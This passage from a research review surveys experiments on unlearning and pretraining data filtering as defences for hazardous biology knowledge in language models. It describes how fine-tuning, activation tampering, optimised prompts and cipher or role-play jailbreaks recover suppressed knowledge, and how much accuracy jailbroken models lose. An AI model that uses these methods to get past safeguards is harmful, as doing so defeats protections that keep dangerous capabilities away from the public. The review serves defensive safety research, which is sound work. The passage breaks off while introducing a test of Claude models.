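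After gradient ascent, a simple form of unlearning that trains the model to predict restricted text badly, the average rating was 1.27. After fine-tuning on general, publicly available text that did not contain the answers, it was 6.2. In a second experiment, the researchers confined the unlearning to a small set of added parameters, with these average ratings for Zephyr-7B:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
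|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model's rating was 5.92, so all three versions regained most of what they had lost. An attacker couldn't have achieved this by restoring the model's ability to compare answer options, because there were no options to compare. But the ratings reflect how relevant and well-formed a reply is, and a fluent, relevant reply can be wrong. A return to 5.2 means the model discusses the topic about as well as it used to, which is stronger evidence than a multiple-choice answer but weaker than a biologist's check of the replies.

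With RMU, by contrast, Hu and colleagues easily restored multiple-choice accuracy but could not get the model to complete sentences on the restricted topic. This is consistent with the wrong and overconfident replies that Łucki and colleagues saw, and it means that RMU's 92% does not measure the share of usable explanations that came back. It doesn't show that the model had lost the knowledge, since another attack might have restored its ability to complete the sentences.

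The paper also suggests why fine-tuning on text without the answers can restore them. Most unlearning methods make each word of a restricted passage less probable but leave the associations between words largely intact. To demonstrate this, the team trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then used unlearning until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on text that contained "Anthony" but never "Mark". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced it in 100% of the tests after enough fine-tuning. The figure was 97% with five appearances, 23% with three, and zero with one.

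If real facts behave the same way, knowledge that appears often in the training documents will be the easiest to restore, and a detail from a single document may be much harder. The topic of the attacker's text also mattered. In the same experiment, fine-tuning on a list of other English names restored the pair in 20% of tests, and fine-tuning on gibberish restored it in 9%.

Recovery also depended on the strength of the unlearning. In one test, the researchers removed a Harry Potter character's name from a model, then fine-tuned it on book passages that never mentioned her. The model named her in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been light, but the name became harder to recover the longer the unlearning had run. A recovery figure for one version of a method therefore may not hold for a stronger one.

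### Eight methods against eleven attacks

The 2024 papers each tested a few methods, using their own test setups. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested every resulting model against the same eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six were tampering attacks, which changed the model's activations or weights. The team saved a copy of the model at eight stages of training with each method and added one published model, for 65 models in all.

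To compare the methods before any attack, they calculated an unlearning score:

score = [(W₀ − W₁) − (U₀ − U₁)] / (W₀ − 0.25)

W₀ and W₁ are the model's accuracies on WMDP-Bio before and after unlearning. U₀ and U₁ are its general usefulness before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the usefulness figure comes from MT-Bench, which rates long written answers, and a quarter each from the multiple-choice tests MMLU and AGIEval. The original model scores 0, and a model that falls to chance accuracy on the restricted topic but loses no general usefulness scores 1.

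Representation rerouting (RR) did best. It steers activations on the restricted topic away from their original direction. RR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 70% to 26% and usefulness by about 0.01, for a score of (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. It lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy almost as far, to 28%, but it also lowered usefulness by 0.38, so its score was only 0.09.

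The table gives the best version of each of six methods. ELM and PB&J are two other methods that suppress a topic while trying to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. All figures are in per cent, and the share is how much of the accuracy lost to unlearning the best tampering attack restored.

| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share of gap recovered | MMLU | Writing, out of 10 | Unlearning score |
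|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 64 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91 | 61 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102 | 59 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85 | 63 | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70 | 59 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93 | 52 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19 | 54 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

The two methods left out of the table, RepNoise and a variant of RMU, reached 65% and 64% under tampering. A high unlearning score did not protect against tampering, which restored nearly all of the accuracy for RR and ELM even though both had almost perfect scores.

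TAR resisted the attacks best by a wide margin, since none raised its accuracy above 36%. But its writing scored 1.2 out of 10, and Che and colleagues found that TAR models had trouble with basic fluency. A developer could hardly release such a model, so they call its robustness unremarkable. Poor writing did not guarantee resistance, since GradDiff's writing was about as bad and its accuracy still rose from 25% to 67% under attack.

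These experiments distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge less well than Deeb and Roger's do. Some of the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers on the restricted topic, so the models may have learned a little from those papers. The best prompt attack also raised the original model's score by five points, although that model had no suppressed knowledge to recover. The RMU model's rise from 26% to 34% under prompt attacks is only slightly larger, so it is weak evidence of recovered knowledge. Its rise to 57% under tampering is too large to explain this way, particularly because tampering raised the original model's score by only one point.

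### Using fine-tuning to anticipate prompts

Che and colleagues also wanted to help developers whose users can only type prompts. These developers can test known jailbreaks, but someone may later invent a better one. The team asked whether fine-tuning a model during testing would give a conservative estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve.

The researchers tried two ways of fine-tuning on biology text, and the better one matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. They then compared fine-tuning with an attack belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Only the team members from the institute knew how that attack worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models.

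This is plausibly because a prompt does not change the weights, so it has to get around the suppression trained into them, while fine-tuning can weaken the suppression itself. If fine-tuning recovers little, a prompt that nobody has tried yet will probably recover little too. The five exceptions show that this does not always hold. A limited amount of fine-tuning may miss a weakness that a prompt happens to exploit.

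The estimate is cautious and can overstate the danger. For the RR model, the best tampering attack reached 66% accuracy and the best prompt reached 28%. If a developer offers the model only as a chatbot, reporting 66% would greatly overstate the danger from the prompts tested. If the developer is about to publish the weights, 66% is the relevant figure.

Some milder forms of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless text, succeeded most on the models where prompts also succeeded most, so they helped predict which models were weak. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all eleven attacks, which suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses. However, all 65 models descend from one original, and each suppression method accounts for eight or nine of them. They therefore provide narrower evidence than 65 independent models would, and another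 family of models might behave differently.

### When the attacker has only prompts

A few months later, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reached a more favourable view of some of the same methods. It tested eight unlearning methods with several kinds of rewording, assuming an attacker who can reword a question and see the model's output and probabilities but cannot change its weights.

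Accuracy hardly changed for RMU, RR and PB&J, and these models kept most of their general ability. Four others, including TAR and GradDiff, also resisted, but they had lost general ability, which probably accounts for some of their resistance. But one type of altered prompt raised ELM's accuracy from about 30% to 57.3% without any change to the model. This closed roughly three quarters of the gap to the untreated Zephyr-7B, which scored 66.5%.

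The study's description of RMU as robust knowledge removal is too strong, given the fine-tuning experiments. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU version of the same Zephyr model on ten examples and recovered 92% of its gap. The two results are compatible because the attackers had different levels of access. Fine-tuning reverses RMU's disruption of the activations, but rewording a question does not get past it.

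The prompt study also provides slight evidence that the RMU model retained the suppressed knowledge. Only 40% of the model's replies were a single answer letter, as the test required, but about 40% of those were correct, well above chance.

Attackers differ in how much effort they put into a prompt, as well as in their access to the model. The optimised prompt in the 2024 experiments raised RMU's accuracy to 53.9%, far more than any rewording did in 2025. Łucki and colleagues tailored that prompt to RMU and used the model's weights to find it, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model. Deeb and Roger also cite work in which handwritten jailbreaks succeeded against RMU, despite its resistance to many automated attacks. A hosted RMU model is therefore better protected than a downloadable one, but the 2025 result is evidence only that simple rewording fails.

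Fine-tuning results need the same care because, as Hu and colleagues point out, an attacker who restored the knowledge in a hosted model might still have to get the questions past a prompt filter.

### Defences and tests in 2026

By 2026, researchers had proposed many methods meant to survive fine-tuning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested ten of them in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026). Nine were forms of unlearning, including RMU, NPO, ELM, RR and TAR, and the tenth was data filtering. The researchers fine-tuned each model under a range of training settings and recorded how long it took to reach 60% accuracy on WMDP-Bio. All ten models reached that score under at least some of the settings.

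Under the gentlest setting, TAR's accuracy stayed at 31%, roughly consistent with Che and colleagues' results. Under the other four, it ended between 61% and 64%. TAR's earlier resistance therefore seems to have depended on how the attacker trained the model, and a real attacker can try again with different settings.

This test measures how much training an attack needs more than how much knowledge remains hidden in the model. The fine-tuning covered the restricted topic itself, so a model could learn answers as well as recover them. Even a Llama model with no unlearning started at 48% and needed training to reach the target score. Comparing the unlearned models with that one gives a rough idea of how much work unlearning adds for an attacker. In one setting, RMU needed about a third more training than the untreated model, and TAR needed about four times as much. The extra third is negligible,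 and even the fourfold increase is small because the untreated model needed so little training.

Rosati and colleagues also built a defence, SpecDef, which rescales some of the model's weights and adds compensating ones, so that the model's answers stay the same but ordinary fine-tuning becomes unstable. When they applied SpecDef to an ELM model and attacked it, the model's language ability collapsed and its accuracy stayed below 20%. They then proved that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can undo it, with effort that grows only with the logarithm of the strength at which the developer applies it. Raising the strength from a thousand to a million would only about double the attacker's effort. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, so the team regards SpecDef as protection against accidental or casual misuse, with limited value against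 a determined expert.

Later defences have concentrated on why recovery is so fast. In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues analysed the directions in which a model's activations vary when it reads restricted text. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Existing unlearning methods mainly change the activations along these directions, and relearning quickly restores them, often by more than 90%. Under simplifying assumptions, the team derived the approximate share of the change that an attack reverses along direction k:

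share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

Here σₖ² is the amount of variation along that direction, T is the length of the attack, and c is a constant unrelated to the c in the RMU formula. If c·σₖ²·T is 3 for a dominant direction, the attack reverses about 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variation, c·σₖ²·T is 0.03 and the attack reverses about 3%. The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore concentrates the unlearning on the directions with little variation.

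MCU resisted fine-tuning much better than plain RMU did. On the biology questions, with Deeb and Roger's split of the facts, fine-tuning raised RMU's accuracy from 26.7% to 49.8%. It raised the accuracy of the best MCU combination only from 22.8% to 26.4%, which closed 9% of the gap. This MCU model scored 64.5% on MMLU, almost the same as the original model's 65.1%, so its resistance did not come from the kind of damage that spoiled TAR.

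Much of the improvement came from CIR, an earlier technique in the combination that removes dominant directions from the training updates. Without MCU, the same combination's biology score rose to 29.7%, so MCU lowered the final score by 3.3 points. MCU's contribution was clearer in cybersecurity, where it lowered the final score from 37.2% to 31.6%. The team did not test jailbreak prompts.

Recovery may also be low because the model has become bad at learning in general, which would make it bad at relearning too. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility that October in *Not All Change Is Damage*. Their defence simulates an attack during training, as TAR does, but was designed to leave the model able to learn other things. They compared it with a version without this feature, using facts about invented authors, and rated replies from 0 to 100 by how much of the correct wording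 they contained.

At their strongest, both versions kept recovery low after an attack, with ratings of 11 for the full defence and 10 for the comparison, against 45 with no defence. But when the team then trained the models to classify news articles, the full defence reached 85% accuracy and the comparison only 74%. Judged on recovery alone, the two would have seemed about equal, or the comparison slightly better.

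Applying the full defence to RMU at its usual strength lowered the rating after an attack from 88 to 52, so the attack still recovered about half of the wording.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, reported a further defence in November. They argue that earlier work relied too much on giving the training problem steep slopes in some directions and shallow ones in others. This weakens the guarantee that training will be fast, but an attacker can still make quick progress if the slope near the released weights is large. Their method therefore also flattens the area around those weights, so that each early step of harmful fine-tuning achieves little. They report better resistance to relearning after unlearning, and their analysis agrees with the limit that Rosati and colleagues proved.

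The February test of ten defences included none of these three. Their developers chose which attacks to test them against, and TAR also looked strong until another team varied the training settings. MCU has the most promising figures on the biology questions, with low recovery and nearly intact general knowledge, but an equally thorough test by outsiders could still change that. The results so far support the view of Casper and colleagues that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

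## Experiments on models that never learned the material

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on unrelated text can restore its answers because the weights still contain the knowledge. A model trained on data with the restricted material filtered out should be harder to attack, because the attacker has to teach the model that material rather than recover it. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, so that is the natural time to leave material out.

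If this reasoning is right, filtered models should respond to attacks differently from unlearned ones. Fine-tuning on unrelated text should not raise accuracy on the restricted questions. Altering the model's internal activations should not help much either, since that only changes how the model uses what it has already learned. Fine-tuning on documents about the restricted topic should work, but only as fast as the model can learn from them. Because this attack teaches the model the material, experiments should measure how much training it requires.

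In practice, "never learned" is an approximation, since a filter misses some documents and a model can infer some facts it has never read.

### A filter in two stages

*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Other open studies of filtering from around that time used models with fewer than 2 billion.

The team built the first-stage blocklist by having a language model pick out specialist terms from 15,231 papers on the restricted topic, then keeping 6,178 that were reasonably specific to it. In tests on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the restricted ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were restricted. To correct this, the second stage used a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to read the flagged documents and put back those it classified as harmless.

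The models trained in two phases, first on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included more science and more question-answering practice. The strict version of the filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A milder version added the classifier in the second phase, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. All the models trained on the same total amount of text.

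Even with both stages running throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation. Mistakes cost more, because a developer who later finds a gap in the filter may have to retrain the model. The study's pretraining runs used a computing contract worth $476,000, and its models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

The table gives accuracies in per cent before any attack. The WMDP-Bio columns use the two corrected question sets, one that shows the options and one that scores each answer separately. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

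| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in second phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

When each answer was scored separately, all three filtered models were close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the models could see the options, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage could come from general biology, documents the filter missed, or shortcuts that survived the correction of the question set. General scores stayed about the same, and the average rose slightly for two of the three filtered models.

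The unfiltered model did not know much. The team trained it only until it passed 50% on the ordinary WMDP-Bio test, and it scores 43% on the corrected set with answer options, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Filtering could therefore lower its score on that set by only about 18 points before it reached the level of guessing. Filtering might work better or worse on a model that would otherwise have learned far more.

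### Ten thousand steps of training

The team then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the restricted topic, for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 300 million tokens. The longest attack in the comparable earlier studies the team lists ran for 3,000 steps.

The comparison models were trained on unfiltered data and then modified with circuit breaking, the rerouting method called RR in the previous section. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning better, and *Deep Ignorance* reports that they outperformed existing methods by more than a factor of ten.

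A second experiment tested the reasoning behind filtering more directly by repeating the fine-tuning with Wikipedia text unrelated to the restricted topic. The filtered models' scores on restricted questions did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. One would expect this if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept most of it out.

In a University of Oxford press release (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, since a model can learn about the topic from documents used in further training. In the February 2026 test of ten defences, the filtered model also reached 60% on WMDP-Bio under at least some training settings.

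The paper is more cautious, noting that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. The team expects good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins. Truly hazardous documents would probably take more expertise to assemble, but nobody has worked out how the effort spent on them relates to an attack's success.

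Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. The researchers tested a small model that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its counterpart trained on unfiltered data, and it was more vulnerable to prompts filled with examples of bad behaviour. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with a harmful request requires no particular facts. A developer who wants a model to decline requests therefore still needs refusal training.

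### A rise in one format only

One attack did better than the reasoning above would suggest. The team optimised a change to the models' internal activations on a small set of held-out questions, then applied it during the test. This raised the filtered models' scores when the answer options were visible, but not when the software scored each answer separately. The team had adapted the attack to each format, so a mismatch between the attack and the test probably doesn't explain the difference.

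*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which help only when the options are visible.

A failed experiment gives some support to the idea that scores can rise without the model learning the restricted material. Hoping to make filtered models harder to teach, the researchers had a language model rewrite the restricted papers so that the technical content was false, then mixed the results into the training data. Scores on the restricted questions often went up. False statements should not teach correct facts, unless the rewriting left some true statements in. The researchers guess that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit patterns in the test.

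Partial knowledge could also explain the difference between formats, since a model that has only partly learned an answer might select it from four options but not rank it first without them. This explanation is less likely here than for an unlearned model, because these models were trained on so little text about the topic.

Either way, the higher score is poor evidence that a user could get correct answers from the model without already having four options to choose from.

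Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack, and also to prompts containing worked examples.

### With the passage in the prompt

To test how well filtered models use information supplied in the prompt, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The team asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models then answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

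Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes anything on the topic. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore address different weaknesses. But no model, including those with both defences, resisted attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied abstracts.

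The main limit on filtering is that models can still use text supplied to them, and many can now search the web. *Deep Ignorance* argues that the model probably adds little in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool directly. Similarly, someone who has the page from Hallam's recipe book can find the word "cardamom" on it without a model.

The reply works well for this test, where the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. It is weaker when the source is long and technical, or when the information is scattered across many documents, because a reader might need help understanding and combining the material. A test made of single abstracts cannot measure how much a filtered model would help with that.

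The ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage for a company that hosts its own model. The team suggests that a provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive material only for trusted users, such as vetted researchers.

### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents misses restricted passages in documents that are mostly about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites the example of GPT-2, an early model that picked up some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. The researchers therefore tried removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

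Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. A language model acting as judge rated the token-removal model's written answers to common health questions as at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, so the effect is not limited to multiple-choice questions.

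The advantage was much smaller under attack. The researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, and undoing token removal took 13 times as much. Apparently, a model that misses nearly all of a subject during pretraining can still learn it fairly quickly when given the material.

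The factor of 1.5 isn't directly comparable to the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies used different tests and baselines. The first measured prediction of medical text and compared filtering with RMU, while *Deep Ignorance* used questions on a narrow topic and compared filtering with circuit breaking. Medicine also appears in many kinds of web pages, so a document filter probably misses more of it.

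The token-removal model could still be trained to refuse health questions, even though it had not learned the subject. After the same refusal training, it declined these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Protein models and a commercial release

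In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a less encouraging result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues), a study of models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving one category of proteins out of the training data made the models clearly worse on that category and largely preserved their performance on others. The effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing category restored the lost performance with modest resources, even for the largest models.

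*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. The result does not transfer directly to WMDP scores, because protein models do not answer questions in words, but it fits the idea that filtering protects a model only to the extent that the attacker lacks the removed data.

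Commercial developers have said less about their filtering. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* noted that several, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, had mentioned filtering without giving precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The Chinese company Moonshot gave some figures in October 2026, when it announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do.

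Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot compared versions on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The released version therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points).

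The most likely reason is that breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing and debugging it, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Removing the documents that mention a specific fact, such as a date or the name of a spice, can remove the model's knowledge of that fact, but it can't remove a general skill.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also doesn't qualify as a model that never learned the material. Moonshot's announcement describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned. The figures measure how much ability the cuts removed, not how hard it would be to restore the missing 9.5 points.

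### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that an attack will be slow. Rosati had also led the February test of ten defences.

They measure information as mutual information, as Deeb and Roger did. For a correct answer Y and a model's internal representation Z, it is

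I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing Z, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If Hallam's is equally likely to use any of four spices, H(Y) is 2 bits. A representation that identifies the spice carries 2 bits of information about it, and one that narrows the choice to two carries 1 bit. If the representation carries no information about the spice, no method can use it to do better than guessing.

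For unlearning, the theorem uses the information that the representation carries about the correct answers. For filtering, it uses the information that the weights carry about the excluded documents. That information is zero if the filter catches every restricted document, the excluded documents are statistically independent of the remaining ones, and nothing else in the training depends on the excluded documents.

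A guarantee would be a minimum number of fine-tuning updates that holds for every model with a given amount of information. The proof assumes that the attacker uses gradient descent, which changes each weight according to how much that change would reduce the error. It also uses the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Two such models carry the same information, so the same minimum must hold for both, and it can't exceed the number of updates needed by the model that needs fewer.

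A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show how low the number can be. Its output is a × b × x, where x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct output is x itself. The error is

error = ½(ab − 1)²

Suppose the developer releases the model with a = 0. The output is then always 0, which reveals nothing about the correct answer. The effect of the first update, with a step size of 1, depends on b:

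- If b = 1, the update changes a from 0 to 1. Now ab = 1, and the model is correct every time.
- If b = 0.1, the update changes a to 0.1. Now ab = 0.01, so the model has gone 1% of the way.
- If b = 0, neither weight changes, and the model never learns by this method.

All three models gave identical outputs and contained no information about the answer, yet one recovered it in a single update and another never would. The absence of information alone therefore can't guarantee that recovery takes more than one update.

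The theorem means that a guarantee of slow recovery requires further proof, not that real filtered models recover in one step. Rosati and colleagues say that such a guarantee would have to limit the progress an attack can make throughout fine-tuning, which requires assumptions about the attacker's methods and step sizes and about how the model's response to training changes during the attack. The guarantee would also have to hold for any equivalent set of weights that an attacker could switch to with little computation.

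The independence condition also covers only a particular collection of restricted documents. Weights that meet it can still contain general knowledge that makes those documents easy to learn. For example, a model trained on a thousand other biscuit recipes will learn Hallam's easily.

### A second test of the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then applied this to two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered one and the one with the strict filter. They rescaled some of each model's weights, which left its outputs unchanged but altered how quickly it learned. They fine-tuned every version on WMDP-Bio for the same number of updates, three times each. The table gives the average final accuracies, in per cent.

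| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

On the training questions, rescaling eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage. On held-out questions, the slowed unfiltered model ended with a slightly lower score than the ordinary filtered one, even though its training data included all the restricted documents. The paper concludes that the original resistance came from how the weights happened to be arranged, and that filtering may have little or no effect of its own.

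The held-out results are the better measure, because a model can memorise its training questions, and they support a more moderate conclusion. The filtered model was 14.7 points behind the unfiltered one before rescaling and 6.0 points behind afterwards. Most of the gap closed, but the filtered model's results varied by about five points between runs, so three runs are too few to tell whether the remaining difference is real.

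Some of the gain may also come from better test-taking. The rescaled model's 54.0% is within the range that larger models reached on WMDP-Bio when they saw only the answer options, and training on test questions is well suited to teaching a model to use clues in the options. The original study trained on scientific papers, so this experiment does not show directly how rescaling would have changed its results. The experiment also does not count against the Wikipedia result, because it did not involve unrelated text.

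The finding also matters for newer defences. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression, which repeatedly trains the model during pretraining to predict medical text badly. To make a 1-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Some of that advantage may come from how the suppressed model learns rather than from the knowledge it lacks. If so, rescaling the weights, which takes little compute, might reduce the advantage.

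## How much accuracy deployed models lose under a jailbreak

Most commercial chatbots still have the restricted knowledge and rely on refusal training and outside filters to withhold it. A jailbreak adds no knowledge to such a model, so an attacker normally can't get a higher score than the same model would get if it never refused. There are uncommon exceptions, such as the optimised prompt that raised the score of a small model that had not undergone unlearning.

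A jailbroken model often scores below this ceiling. The prompt may be long or confusing, and the model then makes mistakes that it would not make if somebody asked the question plainly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name. It can be stated in points or as a share of the baseline:

loss in points = baseline accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak

jailbreak tax = loss in points / baseline accuracy

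*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 64.6% without a jailbreak and an average of 39.1% with one. It lost 25.5 points, so the tax, the share of its original accuracy that it lost, is 25.5/64.6, or 39.5%.

On a multiple-choice test, the jailbreak tax (the percentage of its accuracy a model loses under a jailbreak) can understate how much ability the model has lost, because it can still guess some answers correctly. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so Haiku's tax would be only 61% even if it guessed every answer. After correction for lucky guesses, the share of questions Haiku could answer fell from 52.8% to 18.8%, a loss of 64%.

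### Models that refuse arithmetic

The accuracy a model loses under a jailbreak is hard to measure on truly harmful requests for two reasons. Someone has to judge the quality of the answer, which takes expertise for something like a weapon design. The researcher also needs the model's accuracy without the jailbreak as a baseline, but an ordinary model refuses to answer. Automated judges only partly solve the first problem because they use different definitions of a successful jailbreak, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026).

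Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. The baseline is the same model's score before they made it refuse. They used 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 school mathematics problems, and competition problems at several levels of difficulty. They gave some models a standing instruction to decline the topic and fine-tuned others on refusals. The standing instruction made Llama 3.1 70B refuse more than 99% of the school problems.

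The team could not change Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so they replaced apples with bombs in school problems to make the model's own safety training trigger refusals. Odd wording might itself make a problem harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and potions, and kept a bomb problem only if the model could solve the matching unicorn problem.

The team then tried eight kinds of jailbreak. Without refusals, Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.2% on the biology questions and 93.9% on school mathematics. Some attacks reduced accuracy almost not at all, including fine-tuning that reversed the refusals and prompts containing many worked examples. Others caused large losses. One cut accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, to about 8%, and the largest loss in any experiment was 92%. On the reworded problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy.

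Some jailbreaks brought the models' scores almost back to the baseline, which could not have happened if refusal training had damaged the models' knowledge or skill. The large losses under other jailbreaks therefore came from the attacks.

However, some of those losses may come from changes to the question rather than from the model. The most damaging attacks had a second language model rephrase the request, and a rephrased problem can lose a number or a condition needed to solve it. The team told the second model to leave the question itself alone, but it may not always have done so.

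Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how often the answer was right. This limits what can be learned from tests that only count answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for instance, reports that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across the systems and attacks it covered. These rates measure how often safeguards failed. The accuracy of the extra responses could be anywhere from zero to the baseline.

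Jailbreaking a model by fine-tuning it reduces its accuracy only slightly. This also matters to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, because Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking samples one at a time is not enough to prevent misuse. Their experiments were limited to multiple-choice questions.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks and five Claude models

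For a time, this loss of accuracy seemed to give companies with good filters a little extra protection. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper on the filters around Anthropic's models, describes two classes of attack that got past an earlier version and says they tend to harm the model's capabilities. When Anthropic announced the new filters, it reported that some jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74% to as low as 32%, not far above guessing. But the loss varied a lot between jailbreaks, and Anthropic warned that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduced accuracy less.

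Four months later, Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, published a much larger test. They collected 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty programme, from specialists at British and American government institutes, and from academic papers. Nineteen used a cipher, and the other nine used methods such as role-play. Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, whereas earlier studies relied mainly on academic attacks.

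The team used five multiple-choice tests as harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology: WMDP-Bio, GPQA Diamond, the text questions from VCT (a virology test), and two sets on laboratory work, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios. An attacker would try several ways of asking, so the team tried ten with each jailbreak and with the baseline, and kept the best score in each case.

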